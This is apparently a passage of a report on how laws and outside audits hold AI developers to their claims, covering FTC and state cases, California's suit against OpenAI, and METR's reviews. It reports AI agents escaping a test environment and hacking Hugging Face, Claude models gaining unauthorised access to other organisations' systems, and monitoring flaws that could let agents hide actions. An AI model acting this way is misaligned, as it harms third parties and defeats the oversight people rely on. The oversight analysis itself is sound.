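States have their own consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law and covers any practice likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. In a January 2025 advisory, California's attorney general told AI companies that this law and the state's false-advertising law apply to them, according to Bizcommunity's *California AG puts AI firms on notice, and we know DeepSeek’s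 secret*.

### What must investors prove?

The best-known American rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anyone who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors who sue must also show that the statement caused their loss. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that saying nothing at all does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements.

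Two other rules require less proof. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act against a company that carelessly misleads the people it sells shares to. And if the registration statement for a public offering contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it was even careless. Anthropic therefore took a larger legal risk by putting its compute bill in its October prospectus than it would have by publishing the same number in a blog post.

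| Rule | Who can use it | State of mind to prove | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on deception | The FTC | None | Usually no fine for a first violation; sometimes refunds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | None | Up to $2,500 per violation, for prosecutors only; restitution |
| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC, investors | Intent or recklessness | Penalties, investors' losses |
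| Ban on misleading sales of securities | The SEC | Carelessness, for some violations | Penalties |
| Liability for registration statements | Investors | None, for the company itself | Investors' losses |

Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for securities fraud, but they have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

### Earlier cases over AI claims

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and had not employed lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a lawyer. The lack of testing was enough for the FTC's case, so the agency did not need to prove how bad the legal documents were.

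Workado advertised a tool that it said could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado had said that it built the tool using a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC the model had been trained only on academic text. The tool may well have done better on academic writing, so the 98 percent claim resembles a benchmark score that customers cannot reproduce on their own work. Workado paid nothing under the settlement, but it agreed to keep evidence for future accuracy claims, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

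Pieces Technologies sold at least four Texas hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement that included no fine, Pieces agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. It denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported the rate accurately. The definition of "severe" mattered because a company that counts fewer errors as severe gets a lower rate from the same software.

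Two cases concern human labour that companies did not disclose to investors. Presto Automation, a listed company, said that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that most orders needed human help. In a January 2025 settlement, it ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money. The SEC relied on a provision that a company can violate through carelessness alone.

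The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, depends on intent. Federal prosecutors charged him in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when he knew that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work and that the automation rate was effectively zero. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations at trial.

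DoNotPay, Workado, Pieces and Presto all settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these cases show other companies what officials will pursue but set few precedents for courts. They were also fairly simple. Anyone can test a detector by labeling some texts and counting its mistakes. But OpenAI's 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize's 62.7 percent were both correct for the harness each used. To challenge OpenAI's figure, the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers took it to mean something else.

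### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. The case is mostly about unsafe testing, but the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about how it tests its models.

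In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sets OpenAI's assurances against its own account of events:

| OpenAI's assurance, as California describes it | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It tests experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
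| Its test environments are secure enough to stop models from breaking out | Hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days |
| It uses appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring | It removes or omits safeguards during experiments, and did not follow its own internal policies |

California also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that Bonta's "80 known incidents" are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

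OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading even if its rivals had the same problem and OpenAI has since improved its safeguards.

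OpenAI may have a stronger defence in court, where it could argue that the assurances described its general approach and did not promise that nothing would escape, or that paying customers do not choose ChatGPT for the security of OpenAI's test environments. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) limits the second argument. The California Supreme Court held that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, subject to the Unfair Competition Law, even though they concerned how its shoes were made and not the shoes themselves. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

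California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to make OpenAI's testing safer. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents, the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court accepted a count of about 240,000 violations in a case against Johnson & Johnson over deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, and approved a penalty of $302 million, or $1,250 per violation.

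If a misleading assurance were worth $50 million to a developer, a $400,000 penalty would do little to deter the developer. At 20,000 violations, the penalty from one defendant would equal the gain.

The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

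### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas (first reported by Curi, 2026, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

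The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to misreporting, because FTC staff could compare the advertisements with the internal incident records to check whether the companies promised customers more control over their models than they had. The published accounts of the demands mention no questions about benchmark scores, compute or training costs.

On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). In its prospectus, filed the same day, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to substantial costs and changes to its models. An FTC spokesman said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. OpenAI said that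 safety remained a priority and that it would cooperate. Anthropic did not respond when the technology site Ars Technica asked about the demands.

As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on the allegations in California's lawsuit, and the FTC has announced no findings or charges against OpenAI or Anthropic in its inquiry.

Other cases are pending. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its own lawsuit that OpenAI played down ChatGPT's tendency to make dangerous errors, which is closer to an allegation about capabilities.

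In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four campaign groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the same Californian law. As private plaintiffs, they cannot collect civil penalties, and they ask the court for an injunction.

### What these laws can and cannot reach

Officials normally act after customers have relied on a claim. The FTC's order against DoNotPay became final in 2025, and some of the subscribers the FTC wanted notified had signed up in 2021. A leading AI model may be obsolete within a year, so an order about its benchmark scores could arrive when few people still use the model. Such an order could still restrain the developer's future advertising, because violations would bring fines.

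Officials can demand internal records that show whether a developer knew a published figure was misleading. But they need a reason to start investigating, and the company can resist. They also need a definite statement to compare with the records, such as "98 percent accurate". A claim like "our most capable model yet" is usually too vague to be unlawful.

Investors who are misled do not always have a legal claim either. Someone who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they believed DeepSeek had built a leading model for $6 million would have had a weak case against DeepSeek, which had named the main excluded costs next to that figure.

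These laws also protect particular audiences, here customers and investors. If a developer sends a false FLOP total only to a regulator, no customer or investor has relied on it. Even if the developer publishes the total, it may not be material to customers, who mostly care how well a model works and what it costs to use.

A more serious objection is that lawsuits may discourage openness. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A company that publishes little about its testing gives prosecutors fewer statements to challenge, so lawyers might reasonably advise a developer to cut its system cards to the legal minimum. The FTC's interest in METR could also make companies more reluctant to invite outside researchers.

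California claims that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were misleading, and is using the later incident reports as evidence. A developer can avoid such liability by describing its safeguards accurately, including their weaknesses. Staying quiet has also become riskier, because state and EU laws require developers to report some serious incidents. Some of the disclosures were not purely voluntary either. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 incidents to an attorney general who was already investigating it.

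This reply is convincing for reassuring claims but less so for candid incident reports, which can still help plaintiffs in court. California's rules of evidence prevent plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove fault, but they generally don't protect a company's account of what went wrong. Officials could reduce this problem by seeking smaller penalties when a company reports an incident promptly and fully, much as the SEC took Presto's cooperation into account.

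## What do outside audits check?

Courts and consumer agencies usually examine a developer's claims after customers have relied on them. In an external audit, a party outside the company can check those claims earlier, with agreed access and a stated level of confidence. Most outside checks of AI developers do less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that these checks focus on models' capabilities and behavior, and that most evaluators have only an ordinary user's access.

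### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the answers. A reviewer reads the developer's report and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An auditor of records compares the report with the logs, invoices and raw test results behind it.

| Figure | Testing the model | Reviewing the report | Auditing the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Gives only a rough range | Can reveal figures that contradict each other | Can reveal a false total, if the logs are complete |
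| Training cost | Reveals almost nothing | Can reveal which costs the developer left out | Can reveal missing invoices, or costs assigned to the wrong model |
| Capability score | Can reveal a score that outsiders cannot reproduce | Can reveal missing test settings and weak reasoning | Can reveal discarded runs and altered results |

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark five times, scores 60, 61, 62, 63 and 70 percent, and publishes only the 70. A reviewer sees only that score. A tester who gets 62 percent has reason to be suspicious, but the developer can blame the gap on different settings. An auditor with the test logs can find the other four runs.

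Financial auditors would normally check a company's total compute bill for the year. The accounts don't give a cost for each model, so the auditors' approval doesn't cover a training cost that the company announces in a launch post.

Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed them in August while collecting material for the non-profit evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. On this account, the original count was an honest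 error that Anthropic found before METR had examined anything.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may conclude | What may stay hidden |
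|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, company statements, some internal documents | The tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous skill | Undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of how the company divides its compute, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples |
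| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed compute records, any process or relevant employee | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections by independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

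Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch errors but are unlikely to catch fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, an auditor who asked for the compute records might notice that an engineer had used the wrong chip speed, or that a total covered only pre-training. A developer could still deceive the auditor by keeping a whole run out of those records. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to track what all of a company's chips have done, and they expect auditors at the lower levels to accept claims about compute on trust.

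An audit can also miss false results if it checks only a sample. Suppose a developer has reported 100 test results and falsified five of them. An auditor who repeats ten of the tests at random has about a 58 percent chance of missing all five.

An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might confirm the training compute of a developer's best-known product without learning about a larger model that the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

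They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might be feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, Anthropic let METR read the unredacted risk report, answered its questions in writing and made staff available for interviews.

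### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general.

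In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". It probably falls short of AAL-1 on the scale above, because auditors at that level also test the model.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. If they are right, a more capable model could raise the risk even with equally good safeguards.

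Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the report that the risk was "low", but their endorsement was much weaker than that suggests. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. But the omission made the public version more reassuring, and readers learned this only because METR had seen both.

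Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate response.

### What other reviews of Anthropic found

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found a small factual error in the report. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", which may well have been an honest mistake. METR also criticised the survey's wording and small sample. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

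METR got much more access for a study it published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, it interviewed staff and examined internal data, including the training compute Anthropic used in different areas, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study's length and access come close to AAL-2. But METR set out to estimate the speed-up from data that Anthropic supplied, not to certify that data, so a false compute entry could have escaped notice.

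The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of another part of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just below two, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

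The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close and uncertain that estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

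### How much access does an auditor need?

Developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because they fear losing trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the model, number of queries and size.

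At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it also received the score or word probabilities behind the answer. After that, it received the activations (the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another), first from the layer nearest the output and then from layers closer to the input.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
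| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and larger probes helped more than access |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most |
| Detect lies by the model | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first layer of activations was crucial, and further layers added little |

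In the manipulation task, which is the closest to misreporting, the auditor sends a query and a dishonest developer may return the model's answer to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask how a bank's model would treat an applicant from one group and receive its answer for an applicant from another. The swapped answer can look normal. Layers near the input probably help auditors detect the swap because these layers keep more information about the input the model received.

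More queries and larger probes helped modestly with lies. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies not in the training data, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a developer that refuses access to its model's internals could offer more queries instead. That may be reasonable for a fairness audit, but it would be a bad exchange if the auditor suspects the developer of swapping answers.

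These results apply only partly to leading developers. Two of the three tasks used very small models, and the largest language model tested has about a tenth as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3. The researchers also had thousands of examples they knew to be honest or false, whereas a real auditor rarely has confirmed cases of fraud to learn from. A developer willing to swap answers might falsify the activations too. Activations also can't show what a company paid for its chips or how long they ran, so the study is relevant only to capability scores.

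Real investigators may get less access than the probes did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### Which audits does the law require?

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay for an annual audit. If the audit cost $1 million, the estimated starting price for AAL-2, it would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

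Such an audit could help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, because an auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company had assigned the tiers without publishing them. It is less likely to reveal a false compute or cost figure. Illinois does not require developers to report either figure, so an auditor checking compliance would have little reason to verify one unless the developer's safety framework depends on it. A developer that falsely claims to have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations would also appear to be outside the law and might never hire an auditor.

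Where the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators, the developer chooses them. The evaluators must know the relevant risk, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure. If the developer makes a serious search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

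The AI Office receives any available reports from these evaluators along with the developer's own report on the model. The code asks developers to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see much less. The evaluators could detect an inflated or understated capability score, but they have no general duty to inspect chip logs or invoices. To inspect those, the European Commission would have to use its own powers, which include appointing experts the developer has not chosen.

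### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

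- It assigned auditors to plants at random.
- It paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.
- It sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements.
- In the second year, it paid them more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors had therefore wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and plants reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

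The researchers made the changes at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Inspectors can remeasure a chimney's emissions fairly cheaply. A second team could similarly repeat an AI capability test, but rechecking a compute figure would require logs that the developer might have altered. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, because few organisations have the necessary skills.

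Financial auditing has had similar conflicts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and banned those auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

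Even an auditor with an independent fee can be misled if it relies on the company's documents. The German payments company Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for several of those years EY had not confirmed the balances directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY said it had been deceived by an elaborate fraud. An auditor of training compute could guard against this by obtaining bills directly from the cloud provider.

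### How independent is METR?

According to Scripps News, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free tokens and access to models. It therefore has less reason to please developers than the auditors in Gujarat had to please their clients. But it needs developers' permission to see anything that isn't public.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

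METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence, so it probably does not simply approve whatever the company writes. But it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in its May, October and November reviews. It may have done so because the conclusion was correct each time, but the public record does not contain enough information to test this firmly.

In October Anthropic gave a team of six METR researchers access similar to that of its employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared the team with the much larger teams of examiners at big banks, but still called the access a real step. Six people could check a few important figures thoroughly, but they would struggle to check everything a company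 reports.

### Who decides what the public sees?

Publication terms have varied widely, even for the same evaluators. In July and August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

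| Work | What the company could withhold | What evaluators could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Any part of the review, or all of it | METR reported that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's November study of Anthropic | Any information that was not public | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
| METR and Redwood's study of OpenAI | Sensitive information | They could not disclose individual redactions |

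OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, and the public got a broad summary. In the November study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR warned that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Companies have less control over the findings when evaluators combine results from several of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of these companies had the right to approve the industry-wide findings. But METR cautions that it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

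Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator with both versions could check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an unfavourable result.
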